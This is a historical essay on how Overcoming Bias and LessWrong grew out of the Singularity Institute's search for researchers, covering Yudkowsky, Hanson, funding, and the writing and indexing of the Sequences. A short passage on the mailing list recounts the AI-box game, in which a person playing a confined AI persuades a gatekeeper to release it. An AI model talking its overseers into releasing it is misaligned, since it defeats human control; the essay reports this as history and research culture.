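# Overcoming Bias and the founding of LessWrong, 2006–2009

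## The Singularity Institute before the blogs

Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgement, opened in November 2006, and the community site LessWrong grew out of it in early 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, filled much of both sites with essays on rationality, philosophy and artificial intelligence. He wrote hundreds in under three years, and readers now call the collection the Sequences. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He said at the time that one of his motives for writing was to create rationalists first and later recruit some of them for the institute's kind of work.

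A rationalist, in this circle, is a person who practises rationality as a skill and identifies with others who do. LessWrong's *Rationality*, a later set of summaries of the essays, distinguishes epistemic rationality, which means systematic methods of finding out the truth, from instrumental rationality, which means systematic methods of making the world more as one would like it to be. A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable error in human judgement of the kind that experimental psychologists study. Yudkowsky explains on his personal website that probability theory and decision theory supply the formal mathematics, research on biases shows how people think in practice, and the remaining work is to apply both to life.

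Yudkowsky was 27 when the blog opened. He had left school in the eighth grade, taught himself from then on, and worked outside the universities. He disowns his early writing, and on his website he advises readers to treat anything from 2001 or before as the work of a different person with the same name. His most important change of mind for this history was coming to think that a superhuman intelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology built largely from archived web pages and tax forms, dates this change to between 2000 and 2003.

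Robin Hanson, the blog's other principal author, was an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. His best-known work is on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He too was interested in the far future. His university website hosts *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of replies to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the idea of a technological Singularity.

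### What the institute wanted

People used "Singularity" loosely. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, a mailing-list message of July 2001, Yudkowsky took it to mean the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of human predictions. Emerson (2004), the institute's executive director, similarly defined it in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The bulletin listed several routes to it, including brain–computer interfaces, genetic engineering and computer emulation of scanned brains.

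In practice the institute concentrated on artificial intelligence as the route to the Singularity. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could improve its own design, that the improved machine would be even better at improving itself, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky called a program able to start that process a "seed AI". The bulletin argued for concentrating on AI because a small organisation could contribute more to it than to brain implants, and because AI would probably arrive first. On this reasoning, anyone who wanted the Singularity to go well had to make sure that the AI was safe.

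Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI far more capable than humans that is designed to have, and keep, goals good for humanity. Keeping those goals is much of the difficulty, because a program that rewrites itself might also change its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work of 2001, Yudkowsky stressed that an AI would lack every human tendency that its programmers had not built in. It would have no innate arrogance or empathy, so its designers would have to build in good intentions. By 2004 he was working on "Collective Volition", a proposal for deriving an AI's goals from a model of what people really want.

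From 2000 to 2006 the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines. The institute meant this literally. In its 2004 bulletin, it announced a software project to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and reported that the design framework was nearly complete. The theory of Friendliness was further behind. Emerson reported that the institute's policy was not to begin any project that might endanger humanity's existence until it had proof that the net result would be good for everyone.

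The institute therefore put theory first, and thought few people could do it. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) had set out a broader strategy, but within the year he marked large parts of it obsolete. By then he had founded the institute and thought a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed. In 2001 a correspondent raised the possibility of spreading the programming among outsiders. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: question for the singularity institute people* that some clearly bounded parts might go to a part-time volunteer, but he expected the rest to need "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team". Although the institute's notices asked for programmers, on this view it needed a handful of exceptional theorists who could also program, and a steady income to pay them.

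### Staff and money

Yudkowsky was the institute's only full-time employee until March 2004, when it hired Tyler Emerson as executive director. Michael Anissimov became advocacy director that April, at first part-time, and Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, joined as associate researcher in June. In February 2005 the organisation moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived. These details come from the institute's Wikipedia article, which a blog copied in November 2005 under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005). The article is unsigned and friendly to the institute, but the bulletin confirms the March and April 2004 appointments. At the end of 2005, then, the institute had three full-time people and two researchers, one of whom was Yudkowsky.

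The institute had very little income. In late 2002 Yudkowsky wrote an appeal, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, asking readers to help keep his own post going, and signed it "(Still a) Research Fellow". He listed "building a Singularity movement" among the things the fellowship had already advanced. In March and April 2004 the institute received gifts of $7,000 and $1,200 and two of $200, while five regular donors gave a total of $280 a month. That spring Emerson sought pledges to match up to $10,000 in donations, all to pay Yudkowsky what Emerson called a subsistence salary.

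The institute's funding improved shortly before the blog opened. Between December 2005 and February 2006, the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 in donations from others and joined the institute's board of advisers. Emerson wrote that the institute's vision, and especially Yudkowsky's work, had impressed Thiel, in an email that the longevity blog Fight Aging! added to its post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. The summit, held in May 2006, was the first of a yearly series of public conferences on the Singularity. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program organised it, and the institute was one of three co-sponsors.

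Brandon Reinhart, an outsider who was deciding whether to donate, later examined the institute's tax forms. His *SIAI* (2011), named after the institute's initials, gives an opening balance for 2006 of $95,105. The previous year's form implied $165,284, and Reinhart attributed the difference to 2005 programme spending missing from the earlier balance sheet. Either sum would have paid a few salaries for about a year. He also found that donations rose markedly from 2006, that officers' pay jumped in the same year, and that a few people supplied most of the money. He had expected a broad base of small gifts. In 2007, three donors gave a total of $323,000, including $125,000 from Thiel. The institute already needed researchers, and its dependence on so few donors gave it another reason to want a larger public.

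### The mailing list, the essay and the job description

Before the blogs, the institute's main meeting place was SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran on superhuman AI, transhumanism and threats to human survival. Timelines dates its first message to 6 February 2000, although the history on LessWrong's wiki puts the list's creation at about 2001. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a futurist idea is to people new to it. The name alone must have limited the audience to people already comfortable with the strangest proposals.

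SL4 hosted arguments and sometimes experiments. In 2002 and 2005 Yudkowsky used it to arrange a game in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let him out, using only typed conversation. He won all three games that Timelines lists up to 2005. The gatekeeper in the third was Carl Shulman, who by 2009 was presenting papers as a fellow of the institute, so the list brought the institute into contact with at least one future researcher.

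The list was still busy in the summer before Overcoming Bias opened. Yudkowsky had circulated drafts of two book chapters, one on AI as a risk to humanity and the other on the biases that distort people's judgement of such risks. Bill Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied on SL4 and three other lists, disputing whether Yudkowsky had shown a general problem with AI that learns its goals through training. In pairing the two chapters five months before the blog opened, Yudkowsky was already treating cognitive bias as something people had to understand to think clearly about AI.

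His best-known attempt to teach the necessary thinking was *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning*, an online essay of 2003. Bayes' theorem is the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. In symbols:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E equals the probability of E if H is true, times the probability of H before the evidence, divided by the overall probability of E. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that a test flags 8 of them but also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. Then 107 people test positive and only 8 of them are ill, so a person who tests positive has about a 7.5% chance of being ill. Many people guess a far higher number because they think about the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, a standard example of a cognitive bias.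 Readers didn't need to be interested in AI to follow the essay, unlike most of what Yudkowsky had published through the institute.

The institute also advertised directly. By May 2004 the SL4 wiki had a page titled "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", and Emerson sent readers there for the requirements for team members. He wrote that the team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and was actively looking for "Singularitarians", people committed to bringing about a good Singularity, with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science. Volunteers who met the requirements might start at once. He called the search a top priority and said the institute wanted "the very best we can find". The page seems to have discouraged some people. Readers later remembered its warning that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough.

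### Why Yudkowsky changed course

Evidence from the time shows that the search produced little. Eighteen months after the bulletin, the Wikipedia article named only two researchers, Yudkowsky and Wilson.

Timelines summarises a message of April 2003 in which Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on the theory and practice of rationality to attract such programmers' attention. If the summary is right, he had the idea of using writing on rationality to find AI researchers more than three years before Overcoming Bias existed.

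A later history of LessWrong on the site's wiki, which runs to 2016, gives a fuller explanation. According to this history, Yudkowsky often expressed annoyance and disappointment on the mailing list at people who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem and failed. He then mostly stopped posting to the list to work on the AI problem himself, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the rationality that such research required. In this account, he wanted to create a self-sustaining culture that would keep producing researchers while he returned to his own work.

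The wiki's sequence of events may be unreliable. The text is anonymous, and an earlier revision on LessWrong shows editors adding and moving the passage. It uses the term "AI safety research", whereas Yudkowsky and Emerson wrote of Friendly AI. The sequence also fits poorly with the dated evidence, since Yudkowsky was planning a rationality book in 2003 and was still debating on SL4 in June 2006.

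Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that the direct approach had failed to gain support. In 2011 he recalled that after several years of fruitless attempts to involve other people, he decided to go back and explain the basics. He reasoned that the case for working on AI depends on ideas most people have never learned, such as how to compare the expected benefits of different uses of money. Without them, he thought, a listener would prefer a more appealing charity however good the argument was. If he was right, better advertising for programmers would not have helped, and he first had to teach the background to as many people as would read it.

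### Timeline, November 2006 to May 2009

Most of these dates come from Timelines. Timelines dates the opening of LessWrong to February 2009, but EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates it to early March.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias opens, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its principal authors. |
| 2007 | The institute adds to the purpose on its tax form the creation of a research community for general and Friendly AI. |
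| 10 July 2007 | Yudkowsky's "The Power of Intelligence" appears on the institute's own blog. |
| 8–9 September 2007 | The second Singularity Summit takes place in San Francisco. |
| Late 2007 | Yudkowsky writes a run of essays on evolution that leads to a point about AI. |
| 2008 | AI moves to the front of Overcoming Bias. The institute starts a summer intern programme. |
| 25 October 2008 | The third Singularity Summit takes place in San Jose. |
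| November–December 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on the blog how suddenly a self-improving AI could outgrow everyone else. |
| Early 2009 | Emerson leaves the institute. Michael Vassar introduces himself as its president on 16 February. |
| February–March 2009 | LessWrong opens with Yudkowsky's old posts as its first content. A ban on discussing the Singularity and artificial general intelligence applies there until the end of April. |
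| April 2009 | Yudkowsky completes the Sequences. |
| May 2009 | With the ban over, LessWrong's users may discuss AI. |

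## Overcoming Bias opens as a group blog, November 2006

Yudkowsky could teach that background on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Robin Hanson opened on 20 November 2006 with the backing of a research institute at Oxford. Hanson wrote half of the early posts, and Yudkowsky was one of about twenty authors.

### The sponsor and the founder

The Future of Humanity Institute backed the blog. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded this research group in 2005 to study large questions about human civilisation. Sandberg (2024), who worked there from 2006, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it was small and short of money, with three salaried researchers besides the director. He describes the opening of the blog as a notable part of the institute's outreach. The blog's subject suited the institute, since one of its three main interests was how to think well about highly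 uncertain matters.

Hanson became a research associate of the institute at about the time he started blogging. In a short autobiography, he credits the blog to the freedom to follow scattered interests that came with tenure, which George Mason University gave him in 2005. He thinks a scandal helped him get tenure. In 2003 the press and several US senators had attacked his Policy Analysis Market, a scheme for betting on political events, and his colleagues liked the denunciations.

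The institute lent the blog its name and several authors, but apparently no money. In the founding post, "How to Join", Hanson described the site as brought to readers by the institute, but added that neither the institute nor Oxford endorsed anything on it. He later wrote on the blog's *About* page that none of the supporting organisations had paid anyone to blog. Anyone who wanted to post had to send Hanson a thoughtful essay on the topic at his university address.

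Hanson preferred to call the site a forum. Chris Masse, who ran a blog on prediction markets, quoted Hanson's reasons at the launch in *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery*. Hanson used "forum" for a site where authors mainly talk to each other and don't mind if other people listen or comment, and "blog" for one where they write mainly for readers and share the work of producing something for them. Yudkowsky's plan needed a blog in this sense because he wanted to explain to strangers the basics that specialists can leave unexplained among themselves.

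### The other authors

Masse expected 14 authors, five of them from the prediction-market field. An early copy of the site listed 21, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. They included Bostrom, Sandberg, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, the philosopher Michael Huemer, and Carl Shulman, who had played the gatekeeper in one of Yudkowsky's AI games. The blog eventually had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

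Yudkowsky was a minor contributor in the first weeks. LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* lists 48 posts up to 14 December 2006, of which Hanson wrote 24, the programmer Hal Finney nine and Yudkowsky five.

The posts covered many subjects. Finney described Philip Tetlock's research on expert forecasters, in which "foxes", who thought flexibly and tentatively, did better than "hedgehogs", who did worse than random guessing. Peter McCluskey, a stock-market speculator, wrote about prediction markets and paternalism. He promised in *New blog* (2006) to contribute between once a month and once a week. Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, discussed evidence that self-deception makes people happier. Nicholas Shackel argued that some disagreements are reasonable because people may have evidence and insights that they cannot pass on. Hanson wrote about students who admit to cheating and theft yet think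 themselves more ethical than their peers, and about bosses who take an accurate estimate as a sign of incompetence.

The authors disagreed about what a bias was. On 25 November Bostrom defined it as a non-rational factor that systematically pushes a person's beliefs in one direction. The next day Hanson proposed "cheaply avoidable error", and Yudkowsky called biases obstacles to knowing the truth, which people can identify best from observed patterns of error. By Hanson's definition, an error that took too much effort to avoid would not count as a bias.

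### Why Hanson wanted people to study bias

Hanson began "How to Join" by claiming that people have natural tendencies to error, such as overconfidence and wishful thinking, and that they also tend to believe they have already corrected for them. He proposed that people spend a little less effort on each question and a little more on being less biased in general. The remedies he had in mind included statistical tools, aids for gathering data, and social institutions that discourage bias.

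A prediction market is one such institution. A trader who bets on a wishful belief tends to lose money to traders who don't share it, which gives everyone a reason to be careful. The market price can then be more accurate than most of the traders, even if none of them has learned to think better.

Disagreement was Hanson's other long-standing interest. He had worked on it for years with Tyler Cowen, a colleague at George Mason, and they asked in the title of a joint paper whether disagreements are honest. The theoretical background is a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose that two people start with the same prior probabilities P, and that each then receives some private information, I₁ and I₂. Their estimates of the probability of an event A are

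q₁ = P(A|I₁) and q₂ = P(A|I₂)

If both estimates, q₁ and q₂, are common knowledge (each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), they must be equal. Yet real people knowingly disagree all the time. Either they start from different priors or they fail to treat other people's opinions as evidence, and self-deception about their own judgement is an obvious possible cause.

After getting tenure, Hanson asked friends, family and colleagues which of ten projects he should take up next. He received 56 replies. By his account, which Econlib (2005) reprinted, a book on disagreement came just ahead of a book on "idea futures", his name for prediction markets. Masse, who had received the questionnaire, noticed that Hanson had described the disagreement book in it as his existing plan. Masse suggested that the new blog's first topic should be how to overcome Hanson's biased polls.

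### Bias as the first cause

Hanson made his most ambitious case for the subject in a talk that Arnold Kling, an economist and blogger, reported on Econlib (2007) that August. The argument has five steps:

1. If you have a cause, other people probably disagree with you, at least about how important it is.
2. The people on the other side of a disagreement tend to be right more often than you suppose.
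3. You could therefore be wrong about your cause.
4. Before you attach yourself to it, you should try to reduce the chance that you are wrong.
5. Overcoming bias should therefore be your first cause.

Kling wrote that neither he nor Cowen accepted this, but that they could be wrong. Cowen had compared the problem to statistics, where a biased estimator is one source of error among several. Others include insufficient data and lazy researchers, so he saw no reason to put bias first. Hanson replied in Kling's comments that if biases in choosing causes are usually large, it is hard to justify giving them a low priority. A reader objected that if only reasonable people put their causes aside to work on their biases, only unreasonable people will be left pursuing theirs.

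In *Is Overcoming Bias Important?*, Hanson then argued at greater length that beliefs contain many errors and that reducing error is worth substantial effort. Some errors have causes peculiar to one situation, but others follow stable general trends. By reflecting on the causes, people can address a substantial fraction of them with workable adjustments to their habits of thought and social institutions. Adjusting for a general trend often takes less effort than dealing with errors one at a time. He concluded that people should be willing to put substantial effort into studying general trends in error.

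This conclusion is more modest than the one Kling reported, since a person can make substantial sacrifices for something without putting it ahead of every other cause. It also depends on the factual claim that workable adjustments exist, which Hanson asserted in the post without offering evidence.

Hanson complained in *Tyler Finds Overcoming Bias Is important, For Others* that neither critic had answered him. Kling answered at about the same time, in a second post on Econlib (2007). He compared the search for truth to a parlour game in which a player guesses and hears "warmer" or "colder". Someone who makes many biased guesses in half an hour may finish closer to the answer than someone who makes one unbiased guess. The only bias that really worried him was confirmation bias, because a player who hears "colder" as "warmer" gains nothing from further guesses.

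Adrian Tschoegl, one of the blog's authors, added an example from his training as an infantry officer. A soldier walking through a wood to a point on a road does better to aim deliberately to one side of that point. Small errors will push him off course anyway, but because he aimed to one side, he will know which way to turn when he reaches the road.

Kling's reply is persuasive where feedback is quick and clear. It is less persuasive for a cause whose results will take decades to appear, because feedback may come too late to act on. Hanson's interest in the far future gave him more reason than most economists to worry about bias in advance.

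Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, defended Hanson on Econlib (2007). He wrote that telling people to avoid error is like telling investors to buy low and sell high, whereas naming a bias is like telling them when prices tend to be low. He conceded that truer beliefs do not improve the conduct of people with bad enough values. Cowen replied that bias motivates people and that a less biased Caplan would get less done. Hanson asked whether there was any evidence that less biased people lack motivation.

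### Yudkowsky's first posts

Yudkowsky's first post, "The Martial Art of Rationality", appeared on 22 November 2006. He wrote that learning to make a fist doesn't require huge muscles, and that rationality is likewise a matter of training brain machinery that everyone has. He asked why a city has plenty of martial arts schools but no schools of rationality. Part of his answer was that techniques of thought are harder to check, demonstrate and pass on than physical ones. Onlookers can see whether a martial arts student has broken a board, and a teacher can correct a badly shaped fist.

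Yudkowsky believed that the materials for an art of rationality had recently become available in Bayesian probability theory, evolutionary and social psychology, and the experimental study of biases. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *2006 Articles/Summaries*, the remaining task was to develop techniques from this theory and especially to communicate them. He briefly mentioned artificial intelligence as the problem that had taught him what he knew about rationality.

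Four days later, in *Why Truth?*, he gave three reasons for wanting true beliefs: curiosity, usefulness and morality. Usefulness provides an outside check, because a designer whose aeroplane falls out of the sky learns that something was wrong with the reasoning. He was wary of morality as a motive because people who treat rationality as a duty may follow its customs, get the wrong answer and insist that they behaved properly. His example was Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who puts the ship's chance of survival at 2.234% in situations it survives nine times out of ten.

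Yudkowsky's December posts took up topics Hanson worked on. In "The Proper Use of Humility" he argued that admitting one's fallibility should lead to further action rather than excuse inaction. "The Modesty Argument" discussed the idea that people who disagree should each move towards the other's opinion. According to *Overcoming Bias Summaries* (Zahra 2009), Yudkowsky held that a person should take other people's views into account, but not symmetrically. On this view, someone who has reasoned better need not meet a worse reasoner halfway. Hanson put much more weight on the chance that the person who feels sure of having reasoned better is the mistaken one.

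Yudkowsky wanted to train individuals, while Hanson was content with arrangements that produce accurate beliefs from people who remain biased. Hanson later answered the martial-arts comparison in *Rational Me or We?*, a post for LessWrong. He agreed that martial arts make sense for someone who expects to be alone and unarmed in a dark alley, but argued that most people do better by coordinating to live in peaceful neighbourhoods and paying someone else to learn to fight.

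Yudkowsky was open about having a further purpose. In an early comment exchange on the blog, he told Hanson that, in the short term, he was "just here to collect technique and allies" for a goal to which he gave overriding priority. He did not name the goal in that sentence, but he was a full-time researcher on Friendly AI.

### What the association gave Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky had no degree or university post, but Overcoming Bias listed his name with those of professors, near the word "Oxford". A notice of 23 November, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), described the blog as part of the Future of Humanity Institute and counted him, with Bostrom and Hanson, among the "group of philosophers" behind it. Hanson's disclaimer ruled out any endorsement of Yudkowsky's views, but a casual reader could easily have missed it.

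He already knew several of these people. Cowen and Hanson thanked him, along with Bostrom, Finney, McCluskey, Huemer and Kling, in the acknowledgements of *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), although they misspelled his first name. In the summer of 2006 he had circulated a chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, for a book that Bostrom was co-editing. The blog made these connections public and let him publish without waiting for an editor.

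The blog also brought Yudkowsky readers who had never heard of SL4. Readers of economics blogs already knew Hanson, who had been a guest writer on Cowen's Marginal Revolution in 2005. Five weeks after the launch, Kling called Overcoming Bias "the deepest intellectual blog that I have found" on Econlib (2006), and in January he wrote on Econlib (2007) that he could not praise it enough. That March, a post on Econlib (2007) quoted Yudkowsky at length on people who take pride in confessing their biases but have no plan for correcting them. Its only introduction was "From Eliezer at Overcoming Bias", with no mention of the Singularity, so economics readers met him as a writer on human error.

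Much of the credit still went to Hanson. In *Expert Sitings*, a column for *Foreign Policy*, Cowen (2007) recommended the blog for its daily tips on overcoming bias and named only Hanson.

Some of the economics readers were critical. In a comment on Kling's report of the August talk, Barkley Rosser wrote that Yudkowsky could be "especially arrogant and biased", though provocative and clearly very smart. Another reader, Matthew C, had given up on the blog after a commenter addressed one of its authors, evidently Yudkowsky, as the leader of a project that might irreversibly determine the whole future, which reminded him of "cultic messianic thinking" he had met in organised religion. A third reader had the impression that Matthew C was really unhappy because people on the blog had dismissed his case for psychic powers.

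## The daily essays and their assembly into the Sequences

Yudkowsky wrote roughly 55 posts for Overcoming Bias in its first eight months. In August 2007 he began posting every day, and he wrote most of the Sequences over the next 21 months.

### One post a day

On a page of his website, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the daily posts from August 2007 to May 2009. He writes that he suspected he could write faster if he required himself to publish daily, and calls the experiment "a smashing success". The page has a 2008 copyright notice but mentions events from 2009, so he must have revised it once he knew the result.

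Yudkowsky gave much the same reason at the time in *Why I'm Blooking* (15 September 2007), where he said that he suffered from "writer's molasses". A single paper took him four months of full-time work, although he could write most emails about as fast as he could type. He suspected that with formal documents he kept rereading and adjusting old passages instead of writing new ones. A daily deadline left little time for that, so he would try to finish a post within an hour, or three, and publish it before he thought it perfect.

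Yudkowsky described his posts as raw material for a "blook", a book edited from blog posts, on which he could collect comments as he wrote. He refused to promise that he would finish it. One commenter doubted the method, citing Tyler Cowen's latest book as by far his worst.

In the first weeks of the routine, Yudkowsky had to prepare two talks for the Singularity Summit of 8–9 September. He believed he could write only a limited number of words per day, so he expected to suspend the blog until the summit was over. Instead he kept posting while he prepared the talks, but slept and exercised less.

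An index made later by a reader, Zahra, broadly supports the claim that Yudkowsky posted daily. It numbers his posts in order. "Why I'm Blooking" is number 101, and "Hiroshima Day", which presumably appeared on the anniversary, 6 August 2008, is number 441. That makes 340 posts in 326 days, or slightly more than one a day, though the count includes collections of quotations and notices of meetups.

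Meanwhile, on the blog's first anniversary, Hanson announced in *Overcoming Bias After One Year* (2007) that he would cut his posts from six a week to three. He expected Yudkowsky to continue daily "at least for a while". Hanson wrote that blogging was less of a conversation than he had hoped, even among the co-authors, and that he wasn't sure anyone would build on ideas published this way. Yudkowsky was already getting around this problem by building on his own posts, and from then on he wrote more than twice as many as Hanson.

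### How an essay worked

A typical essay dealt with one idea. It opened with a story, a puzzle or a psychology experiment, drew a general point from it, gave the point a memorable name, and linked to earlier essays for background. Many essays didn't follow this pattern. Rob Bensinger, who edited the essays for the institute in 2015, wrote on LessWrong that their style drifts from "cryptic allegory to personal vignette to impassioned manifesto".

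The names mattered because later essays could use them as shorthand. "Belief in belief", for example, means thinking that one ought to believe something without expecting the world to behave as if it were true. Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, a magazine essay on the rationalists' early writing, mentions their fondness for tidy taxonomies, epigrammatic laws and twists on existing concepts, and gives "Pascal's Mugging", the title of a Yudkowsky post from autumn 2007, as an example of a twist. Pascal had argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger threatens to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless given five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number can be so large that a simple calculation of expected harm still favours paying. Readers later treated coining such terms as part of an essay's content,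 and LessWrong Wiki's *2008 Articles* has a column for the concepts each post introduced or discussed.

"The Bottom Line", from September 2007, is a short example of the form. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one of them contains a diamond. Various signs suggest which box it is, but none of them is reliable. A clever arguer offers his services to whichever owner will pay more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B therefore contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out those that favour box A.

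Yudkowsky's point is that the arguments above the last line can't make that line any more likely to be true. Bayes' theorem shows why. Let B mean that the diamond is in box B, and W that the arguer writes "box B" at the bottom. He writes it because of a bid, wherever the diamond is, so

P(W|B) = P(W|not B), and therefore P(B|W) = P(B)

A listener who gave box B a 50% chance of holding the diamond should still give it 50% after seeing the conclusion. Suppose instead that an honest inquirer weighs all the signs first, and that this method leads to "box B" 80% of the time when the diamond is there and 20% of the time when it isn't. The inquirer's conclusion should then raise the listener's estimate from 50% to 80%.

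The essay then turns from the hired arguer to the reader. A driver whose brakes squeal, and who doesn't want to pay for new ones, can look for reasons why the car needs no repair. However good those reasons sound, the driver's safety depends on how he reached the conclusion, in this case by ruling out expensive repairs. Yudkowsky adds that he means this as a caution about one's own thinking, not as an all-purpose reply to people one disagrees with.

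The signs that the arguer lists in the story may all be genuine, so a listener can't simply ignore them. In the next essay, "What Evidence Filtered Evidence?", Yudkowsky argued that the listener has to allow for how the arguer selected them. The essay after that, "Rationalization", gave a name to reasoning backwards from a conclusion. "A Rational Argument", which came after a list of recommended reading, is about a campaign manager who wants to make a rational case for a candidate who has already hired him. Each essay is easy to read alone, but in the later ones Yudkowsky assumes that the reader remembers the sheet of paper.

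### Links and the archive

Yudkowsky began many posts with a line such as "Followup to" and linked to earlier essays throughout the text. He could explain a term once and link to the explanation afterwards, which let him write about difficult subjects in short daily pieces. It also meant that new readers had about one more essay of background to catch up on each day.

The links drew some people in. The blogger nameandnature (2008), who had been reading "quite a bit of the archives" that October, admitted to making a number of comments that referred to old posts. Others probably gave up. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's announcements guessed that every day newcomers arrived in the middle of a series, found a hard post and never came back.

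In the comments on *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns* (Unnamed 2011), a reader who had joined in 2010 recalled that it was easy to find what an essay depended on, though following the links soon filled the screen with open tabs. It was much harder to find what came after an essay, especially when the reader had reached it through a third link in a row. Another user replied that there was a "next" button, but only after clicking "Article Navigation". The first reader had visited the site for ten months without noticing the button.

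Yudkowsky called the material "heavily interdependent" and recommended reading it in chronological order. That didn't fully solve the problem, because he had gone back and edited some early posts to refer to later ones, as one reader noticed.

### Readers' indexes and the wiki

Readers started to organise the archive while Yudkowsky was still adding to it. In September 2007 one reader was considering a page that would show all of Yudkowsky's posts and how they were related. Another later put all his posts for the blog on one very long page.

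Andrew Hay, another reader, wrote a program that drew the connections as a graph. Yudkowsky announced it in 2008 in *Eliezer's Post Dependencies; Book Notification; Graphic Designer Wanted*. Each post was a point, with arrows joining it to the posts it named as background. A commenter worked out that the arrows' colours stood for different labels: black for "followup to", blue for "previously in series", green for "continuation of" and cyan for "prerequisite".

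Someone suggested removing the graph's redundant arrows. If C depends on B and B depends on A, a reader already knows to start with A, so an arrow between A and C adds nothing to the reading order. The reply was that such an arrow is still useful because it shows that C returns to a point made in A. The graph included only explicitly labeled dependencies. Another reader had tried to include every link between the posts, but the drawing software crashed each time.

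Zahra's index of April 2009 shows how much work summaries required. He wrote one sentence for each of the first 27 posts and listed only the titles of the hundreds after that. The job was better suited to a group, and by then a group could use the LessWrong wiki. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the wiki's creation to 12 March 2009, shortly after Yudkowsky's old posts had moved to the new site. Volunteers wrote summaries there, sometimes more than one for the same essay. LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* has three for "Why Truth?", ranging from a sentence to a paragraph.

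The wiki also grouped essays by theme, and these groups were the "sequences" that gave the collection its name. As Bensinger, in *Original Sequences*, explains, they took in only about half of the essays. Editors put the more important ones in bold and indented those that were digressions. They called four groups "core sequences":

- "Map and Territory", on belief and evidence
- "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions", on explanations that explain nothing
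- "How to Actually Change Your Mind", on resisting evidence and how to stop
- "Reductionism", on understanding things through their parts

The labels "major" and "minor" referred to a sequence's length, not its importance. "The Bottom Line" became the fourth essay in a group called "Against Rationalization", alongside posts from other months, and the reading list that had interrupted the original series disappeared. Two readers, XiXiDu and Academian, made shorter guides. Academian's was for people with a background in science.

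### The rerun of 2011

By 2011 LessWrong's users were telling newcomers to read the Sequences, but many never did. In *New Less Wrong Feature Rerunning the Sequences*, Alexandros and Unnamed (2011) proposed to restore the original daily pace by posting a link to one essay and a summary of it each day, in the original order. They counted 702 posts, from "The Martial Art of Rationality" in November 2006 to "Practical Advice Backed By Deep Theories" in spring 2009, leaving out open threads, administrative notices and collections of quotations. The rerun began on 19 April 2011 and, at one post a day, would take almost two years.

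Unnamed explained that for many people reading new blog posts is fun while going through an archive is work. It is also hard to have a lively discussion under a post several years old. The organisers hoped that a fresh post each day would give people something to read and argue about together.

The reruns drew little discussion, as one user soon remarked. Before a quarter of the posts had appeared, another user, Grognor, called the project a waste of bandwidth that split each discussion between two places and helped nobody who had missed the start. MinibearRex, who was helping to run it, replied that several people had thanked him privately, including some who read the site but never commented. He thought there was less to argue about because by 2011 the site's regulars largely accepted what had been, in 2007, one man's strange opinions on Hanson's blog. Volunteers also filled in missing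 summaries on the wiki as the rerun went along, which was a lasting benefit.

### The book of 2015

Yudkowsky's plans for a book were much more elaborate than what eventually appeared. In *Penguicon & Blook*, in March 2008, he wrote that he would finish the long series on rationality, perhaps spend another month or two on transhumanism, and then cut back to four posts a week. On the free days he would compile e-books of about 50 pages each. He would then collect them all in a 500-page hardcover, and finally write a short popular book and look for an agent who thought it could be a bestseller.

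A commenter asked what the book was for, since everyone involved with the institute already read the blog. Yudkowsky answered that seven years after publication he would be able to hire researchers who had read the popular book as graduate students, then the long one, then a few dozen technical mathematics books. Hedge fund traders who had read the popular book as undergraduates would pay for these researchers. He added that most of the people then coming to the institute had read things he wrote ten years earlier, which he had since come to consider garbage. So at the height of the daily posting, he already saw the essays partly as a slow way to find staff and donors.

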